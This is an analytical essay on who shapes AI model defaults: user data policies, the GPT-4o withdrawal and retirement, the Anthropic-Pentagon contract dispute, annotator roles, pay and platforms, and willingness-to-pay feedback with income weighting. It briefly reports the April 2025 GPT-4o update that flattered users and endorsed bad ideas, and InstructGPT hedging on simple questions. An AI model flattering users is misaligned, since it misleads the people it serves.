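Businesses may bring in much of the money, but under current terms they supply little of the conversation data. OpenAI trains on individual ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). Opting out covers only new conversations. OpenAI also does not train on Temporary Chats.

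By contrast, OpenAI does not train on businesses' inputs or outputs unless they opt in, for example by giving feedback in its testing tool for developers. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* extends this policy to the versions of ChatGPT for universities, teachers and healthcare.

Anthropic makes nearly the same distinction between consumer plans and other services. Its 2025 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* allows it to train on chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max users who agree. Anthropic keeps these users' data for five years, compared with 30 days for those who don't agree. The terms exclude Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and data sent through the API, which businesses use to build on the model. A privacy update that took effect in July 2026 still lets users choose.

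Anthropic presented the 2025 change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in, where Anthropic trained on conversations only if users turned the setting on, to opt-out, where it may do so unless they turn it off. Many people never change a setting, so the default affects who gets represented. Other companies commonly have similar terms. James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, lists Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI alongside ChatGPT and Claude as chatbots that collect conversations to improve their responses.

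As a result, the people who pay for a model are largely different from the people whose conversations train it. Businesses provided around 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to press reports in 2025. Yet a bank with thousands of employees on Claude for Work contributes none of their conversations to training by default, while a student on the Free plan may contribute all of hers. Businesses wanted this arrangement because it protects their trade secrets and client data, and they have other ways to tell a developer what they want, such as talking to its sales staff.

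Consumer feedback can change a default. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Users had rated only individual answers, but those ratings, together with other changes in the update, produced a default that OpenAI and many users disliked.

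The chat data also doesn't give each person an equal voice. Someone who chats all day appears in it far more often than someone who asks one question a month, and paid plans allow more messages than free ones. People who opt out for privacy are left out. Developers also choose what to learn from a conversation. Anthropic's stated purposes include improving coding and the detection of harmful content, and a user's chats could serve either purpose without her preferences about tone or politics having any influence.

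### Pressure over access and contracts

A customer who dislikes a developer's decision can leave, and in *Fine-Tuning Games* this option gives specialists their bargaining power. If the only specialist leaves, the project ends. When one of many leaves, the developer loses that field's revenue, so large customers should have more leverage than small ones.

After enterprise customers objected, Anthropic dropped a rule that it would keep their data for 30 days and replaced it with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, according to The Business Index's *Anthropic Reverses Data Policy As Customers Push Back Before IPO* (2026). The customers had alternatives. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are looking at open models, which they can run on their own machines. Anthropic's concession was real, but it changed a contract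 term and not how Claude answers.

#### GPT-4o

Consumers have had some success too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected that the new model felt cold, and some had become attached to the old one. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, but not for free users who missed it just as much.

When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, it restored access to an existing model without training anything. But the complaints seem to have affected training too. OpenAI made GPT-5 itself warmer about a week later, and afterwards said that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Those models also served people who had never paid or complained. The evidence for this influence is OpenAI's own account, and a company has reasons to say that it listened, but the account is consistent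 with what it released.

The reprieve ended in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. If that figure included free users, most of the people counted could not have chosen GPT-4o. Developers who paid for API access kept the model longer. OpenAI will shut down the last standard versions in the API on January 14, 2027, eleven months after subscribers lost access. It gave three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less.

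The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026. Users flooded a Reddit question session with Altman to ask for the model back. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI release the finished model's parameters, without the training data or methods, so that people could run it themselves and OpenAI would not have to keep serving it. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November, users again complained, saying that GPT-6.2 was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). These users are presumably a small minority, but they care a great deal, and the number of people using each model doesn't measure that.

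#### The Pentagon

The largest public dispute between a developer and a buyer involves Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms for national security customers were looser than its ordinary terms but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

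Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The label also keeps defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

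Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

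The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a contract, but Claude's training was also relevant. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court observed that Anthropic also builds restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Even if Anthropic had signed a contract allowing every lawful use, Claude might still have refused some of those uses. To get the behaviour it wanted, the department would also have needed Anthropic to change Claude's training in general or train a separate version.

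The Pentagon has not yet obtained the term it wanted, and there is no public sign that Anthropic changed Claude's training in response. But other developers have seen what can follow a refusal. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands. The pressure was only partly financial. Any customer can cancel a $200 million contract, but only a government can also tell its other suppliers to stop using the product. A government can also claim to speak for its citizens, and the majority relied on something like that claim when it left the President and the Secretary to balance the risks.

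#### National versions

Governments can also buy their own version. Officials use Claude for Government under separate commercial terms. OpenAI went further in May 2025 with OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offered governments a ChatGPT for their citizens, customised to the local language and culture.

A national version of this kind would be made for one customer, the government, but would become the default for a whole country. People who dislike how a bakery has adjusted a model can write to another bakery. Citizens whose schools and public offices use the national chatbot may not have such an easy alternative, and they could influence its settings only indirectly, through elections, in countries that hold fair ones. Adapting the chatbot to a local language is mostly harmless, but adapting it to local "culture" could include changing how it discusses religion, history or the government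 itself. OpenAI's promise about objectivity in its own products would offer only limited protection, because OpenAI's summary of it refers to system messages, and a government could ask for further training instead.

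## Do the people paid to label data have a say?

Customers pay developers, and developers pay annotators to judge what their models write. An annotator's choices become part of the data that trains the reward model, so she affects the developer's model more directly than most customers do. But whether that model reflects her own values depends on what the developer hired her to do.

### Three roles for annotators

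*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, annotators extend the designers' judgment by answering as the designers would if they had time to look at every case, so designers can overrule answers they think are wrong. In the second, annotators provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, and designers who ignore good evidence are making a mistake. In the third, annotators have authority as representatives of the public, so designers should follow their decisions even when they disagree.

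Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model should repeat a crude joke. Each role calls for a different way of running the project:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who tend to agree with the designers | Does the joke fit company policy? | Against the designers' answers or other annotators' | Majority vote |
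| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, would the joke harm anyone? | Against other annotators' answers | Usually majority vote |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find the joke offensive? | Neither comparison fits | Record the share who say yes |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the model be able to repeat the joke? | Neither comparison fits | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

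Checking annotators' answers against the designers' own makes sense only if the annotators' job is to apply the designers' judgment to more data. If a developer hires doctors to check drug doses and drops the ones who disagree with its engineers, it will be left with doctors who repeat the engineers' opinions. If it wants to know how many people find a joke offensive, dropping annotators who disagree with the designers will skew the result.

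The right way to combine answers also depends on the role. Suppose three annotators check a fact, and each is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of them will be right 78 percent of the time, so a vote removes some of the errors. But suppose 70 percent of the public finds a joke harmless and 30 percent finds it offensive. With enough annotators, a majority vote will almost always record the joke as harmless, and the training data will not show that anyone finds it offensive.

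Annotators have a say in their own right only when they act as an authority, and that role is hard to get. Coyne argues that taking a labelling job doesn't by itself give anyone authority over a model. The annotators would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer would have to agree to follow their decisions. One objection is that annotators answer to the people who pay them. Coyne replies that governments sometimes create independent agencies that then supervise the government itself. But an agency stays independent only if the government can't dismiss its staff for decisions it dislikes, and most annotators have no such protection.

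Coyne finds the authority role in at least two research papers. One introduces "jury learning", which lets the user of a toxicity classifier choose which groups of annotators decide, and in what proportions. This can give a minority more weight than a majority vote would, although the user still picks the jury. Coyne also warns about companies that advertise their annotators' independence while keeping control, which shifts some of the blame for bad outputs onto people who had little influence over them.

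Coyne recommends splitting the work by type of question rather than choosing one role for everything. Experts would give evidence on medication doses, and a representative sample would do so on what counts as offensive. Representatives of the public would have authority over whether a model takes a stance on political controversies. Developers would settle matters of style themselves, since there is no right answer and the product is theirs.

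The assignment of style may be the most doubtful of these, since tone was part of what users missed about GPT-4o. The proposal also leaves open how much weight each type of question should get when the answers conflict. If the developer sets those weights, it keeps a good deal of control.

### How OpenAI's annotators worked in 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The labelling project is now fairly old, but it is one of the best documented.

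A typical ranking began when a customer typed a prompt into OpenAI's test page. OpenAI filtered out personal information, and a model wrote between four and nine answers. An annotator hired through Upwork or Scale AI then ranked the answers from best to worst. One ranking could produce up to 36 preference labels, one for each pair of answers. OpenAI hired about 40 annotators, and the reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 830 per annotator if they shared the work equally. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one annotator judge each comparison.

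One annotator's taste could therefore noticeably affect the reward model. But OpenAI's researchers had selected the annotators partly for agreeing with them. Applicants flagged sensitive texts and ranked outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own, treating 75 percent agreement as a rough minimum. The researchers also graded applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts.

The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne therefore treats InstructGPT as a case of annotators extending the designers' judgment. It wasn't a pure case, because OpenAI also asked applicants which cultural groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge. OpenAI was seeking evidence from annotators, which is hard to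 reconcile with turning away people who disagreed with the researchers.

OpenAI's instructions could change an annotator's rankings without changing her values. It told annotators to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same annotator could therefore rank a useful but risky answer at the top in training and near the bottom in evaluation.

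At least one instruction to annotators may have produced a default that nobody wanted. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

Annotators still had some room for their own taste. They agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. A separate group that OpenAI hired without the screening test agreed slightly more often, at 77 percent, so the screening doesn't seem to have made annotators' judgments more uniform.

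According to Coyne, Anthropic's researchers on an early project, by contrast, let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and chose them for the quality of their conversations, not for agreeing with the company. This treated annotators as sources of evidence and gave their own values more influence. But the researchers also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, so some of the researchers' views probably influenced the annotators.

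### Platforms, bans and pay

OpenAI's annotators could ask the researchers questions, but many people who label data have no contact with the client. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied workers on three online platforms in Venezuela and at an outsourcing company in Argentina between 2019 and 2021. They analysed 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. Most of the tasks involved sorting images or moderating posts, not ranking a chatbot's answers, but chatbot developers have also hired through platforms and outsourcing companies.

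Clients wrote the categories and judged accuracy by whether workers agreed with them. As a German engineer put it, "noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines". A Venezuelan worker called Gonzalo described a hate speech task in which the client would not have counted "kick the latinos out" as hateful. He said a Latino would read it differently, but the client would mark that reading as wrong. A company building a hate speech filter could have learned something from him, but its checks penalised him for giving his reading.

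Another client told workers in its instructions that it valued their individual opinions, then warned that anyone who gave low-quality answers would lose access and pay. Since the client decided what counted as low quality, workers had reason to guess the client's opinion and give that instead of their own.

Workers on the platforms could not send feedback to clients. If a platform banned them, they lost any earnings below its payout threshold, which was between $5 and $12. Some workers shared guides in private online groups, with Spanish translations of the instructions and advice on avoiding bans. The guides helped workers get paid, but also helped clients get the answers they wanted.

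One client did let workers at the Argentine company invent their own labels for vehicles in road footage. But it wanted the labels in "neutral" Spanish, so the workers and their managers spent a lot of time discussing which words the client would consider neutral.

The Venezuelans earned about $20 a week on average when, by their account, the country's minimum wage was about $1 a month. Few could afford to lose their accounts over a disagreement about a label. The Argentine company paid the legal minimum, $1.70 an hour in 2019. TIME reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through an outsourcing firm called Sama took home less than $2 an hour.

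### The shift towards experts

Developers have since moved towards more qualified and better-paid workers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, explains why. To train ChatGPT, companies like Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of people to write and grade answers. Chatbots trained this way became good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, which let models learn by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers now pay professionals to create one by writing detailed criteria for good work in their fields.

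The feature is about a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her marketing job to AI. She found Mercor through a recruiter's advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. Mercor sells training data, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. After an interview with an AI, she signed a contract that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

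Katya joined several hundred people writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and long checklists of what made an answer ideal. Other workers reviewed the results. Managers called the developer only "the client" and didn't say what the project was for. They paused the project after her second day and cancelled it a few days later. In her next job, she graded conversations between a chatbot and real users, partly on whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate.

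A checklist can give its author more influence than a single preference label would, because a developer can use it to grade any number of answers. But someone who doesn't know which model she is training, or for what purpose, can hardly steer the model deliberately.

Experts can earn very high rates. Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that Mercor and similar platforms recruit professionals at $100 an hour or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found listings at $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. DataAnnotation, Surge AI's platform for general work, has advertised rates from about $20 an hour. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives one example of a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

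The work is also insecure. Mercor cut pay by 24 percent on a project of about 5,000 people, according to *Mercor's $10B Business*. According to an extract from Dzieza's feature in Longreads, one playwright was making $10,000 a month, but each job lasts only until the models can do the task.

In Coyne's terms, developers mostly hire experts as evidence about facts, and their pay reflects how hard their knowledge is to find. A lawyer paid $400 an hour influences what the model treats as a good legal brief but has very little influence over how it discusses religion. But professional standards include some values. Someone who grades demand letters must decide how aggressive a good one should be, and whether the model should say anything when a client's plan is legal but unfair. As developers rely more on these experts, their models may pick up more of the professions' habits.

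### Does it matter who the annotators are?

Whom a developer hires to label data matters more if annotators apply their own standards rather than the client's. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* tested what happens when they do. For this study, from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. The questions concerned gender, and the researchers had an unfiltered model write the answers so that some would be objectionable. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85 percent of cases.

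Some of the disagreement was related to gender, politics and race. Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they presumably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not differences on the five-point scale.

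Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on the ratings of different groups, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was about the same size. The effects of training on one quality did not carry over to the other. For example, a model trained on women's toxicity ratings was no more emotionally aware.

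Surprisingly, the groups that gave higher ratings for emotional awareness produced models that scored lower on it. Perhaps stricter raters taught the models more by rejecting more answers. The result may also partly reflect the scoring, which was done by another model, GPT-4o-mini, and may match some groups' idea of emotional awareness more closely than others'. The experiment is good evidence that different annotators produce different models, but we can't conclude from it whose model is better.

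The researchers' own choices had larger effects. They trained the models on the same toxicity ratings five times, handling disagreement differently each time:

| What the researchers did with disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Took a majority vote | 0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

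Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than a majority vote did. That is more than twice the gap of 0.035 between women's and men's ratings, so an engineer who chooses a counting rule may affect a model more than a recruiter who chooses the annotators. The majority vote also left less data to train on, but averaging did too, and it worked almost as well as keeping everything. The format of the question mattered as well, since a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22 percent more than a yes-or-no question. (Other researchers ask annotators for money values, which is a more demanding kind of cardinal feedback.)

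OpenAI had found smaller differences among its own annotators. It divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the preferences of annotators in the groups they were trained on, and 69.6 percent of those in the group left out. But OpenAI had recruited all five groups in the same way, and most of its annotators were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the models would predict the preferences of people from other backgrounds, such as German pensioners.

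### Would better pay bring more influence?

Economists have proposed paying people for data on a much larger scale. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff, Jiménez-Hernández, Lanier and Weyl observe that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's online lives that companies can collect and own. They would prefer to treat it as labour, so that the people who produce data would own it and be paid for it. They argue that this would encourage people to produce more and better data and give them an income as AI takes over other work.

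A few large buyers can hold down the price of data, much as the only employer in a town can hold down wages. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues therefore suggest countering this with competition, regulation and "data labor unions" that would bargain for many people at once. If a union's members also used a chatbot, its developer could lose both data and customers when they went on strike.

This proposal is mainly about income. A higher wage doesn't make anyone's labels count for more, so better pay could affect a model's values only indirectly, by changing who applies or how freely labelers answer.

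The AAAI study suggests that a different mix of annotators would produce a somewhat different model. If higher pay attracted more conservatives or older people, the model's defaults might shift a little towards their standards. But the developer would still decide whom to hire from the larger pool, and no annotator would gain control over the direction of the change.

Better pay might also make annotators more willing to disagree with a client, since workers with savings can take more risks. Miceli and Posada found that poverty and dependence made workers obedient. But a well-paid job is worse to lose, which could make annotators more anxious to please. One client's instructions began "This is a high paying job, a special job", and warned that workers would need careful, accurate answers to keep it. Higher pay would probably increase independence most where annotators could find similar work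 elsewhere.

Collective bargaining has had some success on pay and conditions. Workers at the Argentine company organised and won fixed salaries and benefits, and by 2019 they were negotiating for better health cover and the right to work from home. The company let them work remotely in 2020, probably partly because of the pandemic. But good data still meant data that matched the client's expectations, and the workers had gained no more influence over the labels.

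Other groups have found bargaining harder. WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor that rated AI answers for Google, had laid off more than 200 people during a dispute over pay and conditions. Two former raters filed complaints with the US labour board. Annotators who work from home for an unnamed client, often for only a few weeks, are not easy to organise.

A union could bargain over content as well as wages. It could ask clients to stop withholding pay when an annotator disagrees with them, to record minority answers, or to tell annotators which model they are training. These terms would give annotators real influence, and some would cost the client very little.

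Even then, a union would speak for its members and not for the public. A developer that wants to know what the public thinks, or to be bound by it, would do better to draw a representative sample, and paying the participants wouldn't make them less representative. Paying every user for their data, as Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues suggest, would reach far more people than a union of annotators. But people who sold more data would appear more often in the training data, and developers would buy mostly what they found useful, so they might pay a lot for a radiologist's chats and almost nothing for a pensioner's.

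### When a model does the labelling

Annotators may lose some of their influence. Under constitutional AI and similar methods, a feedback model produces preference labels in place of human annotators. Coyne cites early studies in which such labels worked about as well as human ones or better, at a much lower cost. WIRED reported that GlobalLogic appeared to be using its raters' work to train a system that could rate answers automatically.

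When the only instruction is to "choose the less harmful answer", annotators have to decide what counts as harmful. Constitutional AI usually uses more specific principles, which contain more of their writers' preferences. Where those principles leave gaps, the feedback model relies on what it learned in pretraining. Influence therefore moves from annotators to the people who write the principles and, less deliberately, to those who wrote the pretraining text.

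The first of these groups can be small. Dozens of people worked on OpenAI's Model Spec, compared with several hundred on Katya's first project alone. But anyone can read and criticise a published specification, whereas clients usually keep their instructions to annotators private.

The method also works the same way no matter who writes the principles. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a group of people outside the company chooses them. Coyne points out that the feedback model then extends that group's judgment instead of the designers'.

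## Does willingness to pay measure how much people care?

An annotator who compares two answers usually records only which one she prefers. Her label is the same whether the worse answer has a clumsy sentence or would poison a patient. A developer could instead ask how much money she would give up to get the better answer. Economists have long used this question to measure how strongly people want things. It works fairly well when only one person's preferences matter, but much less well for comparing people with different incomes.

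### What ordinal labels leave out

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the best case for asking about money, which is that training involves trade-offs between prompts. They tracked 100 test examples during a run of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the variant of RLHF that needs no reward model. The model improved overall, but on 27 percent of the examples it ended up worse than it started.

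Suppose a developer must choose between two models that differ on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which the developer values at 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, which the developer values at 0.2 per prompt. Ordinal labels favour B because it wins two of the three comparisons, although the developer would gain 100 from A and only 0.4 from B.

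Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always avoid such mistakes if it has only ordinal labels. The proof needs only two models and two prompts. If the first model gives better medical advice and the second writes better poems, two developers can agree on both comparisons but want different models, because one cares more about the advice and the other more about the poems. Their labels are identical, so an algorithm that receives only the labels will give both developers the same model, which will be the wrong one for one of them. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the developers would label every new pair of answers identically too.

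The theorem rules out only an algorithm that is always right, so one that is usually right may still exist. A reward model's numerical scores are another possible way around the theorem, but they depend on how often annotators prefer one answer to another, which Whitfill and Slocum consider a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the usual formula would treat the two improvements as equally large. They add that most datasets compare each pair only once, so the frequency can't be observed. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar comparisons, but the pooled frequencies still wouldn't measure importance.

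### Asking for dollar amounts

In Whitfill and Slocum's method, an annotator ranks two answers and then enters her willingness to pay for the better one. Call this amount w. Training then chooses the scores r that make the following sum, taken over all comparisons, as small as possible:

Σ (r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − w)²

The gap between two scores therefore comes to match the dollar amount, and the rest of RLHF is unchanged. Whitfill and Slocum also adapted DPO into CDPO, which trains directly on the amounts. They prefer money to a five-point scale because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, while an answer rated 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1. This assumes that the sums are too small to change how much the person values a dollar. They prove that, under this assumption, their version of RLHF always finds the preferred model given enough data.

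To test the idea, Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced labellers from Upwork, for about $15 an hour. The annotators gave more than 25,000 judgments on answers from two existing collections of chatbot conversations. Naming an amount made each judgment take roughly 6 to 10 percent longer. The amounts in the published examples look sensible. An annotator valued getting a proper list of data structures instead of an error message at 6.34, and getting a more formal definition of "nuclear family" at 0.13.

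In the simplest experiment, annotators judged answers to three prompts on which two models differed, then said which model they preferred overall. CDPO picked the preferred model in 90.27 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.29 percent for DPO. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16. Some cases counted as right for both because the annotator liked the models equally. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so CDPO's true advantage may be somewhat smaller.

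They then used the annotators' data to train a small language model, Mistral-7B, with each method. The gains were smaller, and on style there was a clear loss:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer the annotator preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
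| Only cases where the better answer has better substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only cases where the better answer has better style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO got barely more comparisons right, but it did better on the ones that annotators had put a high price on. The method is supposed to give up some style for substance. Whether that trade is good depends on the annotators' prices, and someone who judges a single answer may undervalue a tone that users will live with for months. The complaints about GPT-5's coldness suggest this is a real risk.

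CDPO's advantage also depended on a training setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At one value of the setting, CDPO led 65 percent to 50 percent on the first measure, and at another the methods tied at 34 percent. In a simulation where a computer supplied exact values in place of human ones, CDPO's average score was 50 percent higher than DPO's. Cardinal feedback could therefore help more than it did with the real data, if annotators could provide it accurately.

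None of these experiments tested whether money can compare how much different people care. Whitfill and Slocum say they are modelling the developer's preference, not combining a society's preferences. They divided each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, which measures how widely the amounts vary, so nobody gained influence by habitually naming large sums. The payments were also hypothetical, and some of the values weren't in money. For these, annotators compared each improvement with a reference improvement assigned a value of 1.

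A person may care about something without being able to put a price on it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that people have no common scale on which to weigh them. Whitfill and Slocum's proofs assume that such a scale exists. The developer in their proofs can compare any two models, and would accept some tiny chance of a terrible answer in return for better writing. That seems reasonable for everyday trade-offs between accuracy and polish. But someone who thinks a chatbot should never mock the dead might refuse to name a sum, or might name an arbitrarily large one, and the developer would learn little from either response.

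### Why richer people bid more

Income starts to matter once a developer adds up different people's bids. An extra $100,000 makes much less difference to Bill Gates than to someone with an ordinary income, as Adler (2013) notes in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights*. Adler converts a small sum of money into wellbeing by multiplying it by the person's marginal utility of money, which is the wellbeing that one more dollar would bring. Turning this around gives a formula for willingness to pay:

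willingness to pay ≈ gain in wellbeing / marginal utility of money

A high bid can therefore mean that a person cares a lot or that she would hardly miss the money.

Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. The marginal utility of money is then 1/y for someone with income y. If that person would gain s from a default, the formula becomes:

willingness to pay ≈ s / (1/y) = s × y

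So a person with ten times the income will bid ten times as much for the same gain in wellbeing.

Suppose twelve people must choose between defaults A and B. Everyone has the same stake, 0.001, which is the wellbeing a person would gain from a 0.1 percent rise in income. The figures are invented.

| | Supporters of A | Supporters of B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 | 2 |
| Income of each | $20,000 | $200,000 |
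| Stake of each | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Bid of each | $20 | $200 |
| Total of the bids | $200 | $400 |
| Total gain in wellbeing | 0.010 | 0.002 |

Bids for B total twice as much as bids for A, but five times as many people prefer A, and A also leads by five to one in total wellbeing. Adding up the bids is equivalent to adding up everyone's gains weighted by their income.

A vote gives the right answer here only because everyone has the same stake. If the two richer people had six times as much to gain, 0.006 each, B would produce more total wellbeing than A (0.012 against 0.010), but A would still win the vote.

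The incomes of people who use or train chatbots differ by far more than a factor of ten. An American who earns $52,000 a year has about fifty times the income of the Venezuelan annotators who made $20 a week. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, the American would be willing to pay about fifty times as much as each annotator on a question they all cared about equally.

### Correcting for income

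Governments have the same problem when they use cost-benefit analysis, which adds up people's willingness to pay for a policy. Adler observes that the textbook version would put hazardous sites in poorer neighbourhoods, because the residents would pay less to avoid them. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) describes this kind of result as a measurement bias, because the same effect is measured as fewer dollars when the person affected is poorer.

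The usual remedy is a distributional weight, a number that falls as income rises and by which the analyst multiplies each bid. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising its own proposals, gives this formula:

weight of a group = (national median income / median income of the group)^1.3

Both incomes are adjusted for household size and make-up. The exponent measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. An exponent of 1 means that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income.

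If the national median in the example is $50,000 and the exponent is 1, each supporter of A gets a weight of 2.5 and each supporter of B a weight of 0.25. The weighted totals are $500 for A and $100 for B, which restores the five-to-one ratio of the stakes. With the Treasury's exponent of 1.3, A wins by about $658 to $66. A wins with any exponent above about 0.3, so in this case the developer wouldn't need to know the exact exponent.

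In closer cases, the exponent can decide the outcome. Suppose the two richer people bid $1,200 each, as they would if they had six times as much at stake. With an exponent of 1, B wins by $600 to $500, but with 1.3, A wins by about $658 to $396. There is no agreed value for the exponent, even within one ministry. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which covers how to compare present and future benefits, assumes 1.0 and lists other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5.

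The uncertainty extends beyond the exponent to whether wellbeing can be compared objectively between people at all. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that it cannot, so anyone who chooses weights has to rely on judgment. Some economists estimate the marginal utility of money from the financial risks people take. Hammitt considers this a logical error, because choosing one gamble over another shows only which gamble a person prefers, not how much better off she would be. Adler defends the method, but only by also assuming that people are neutral towards risks to their wellbeing itself.

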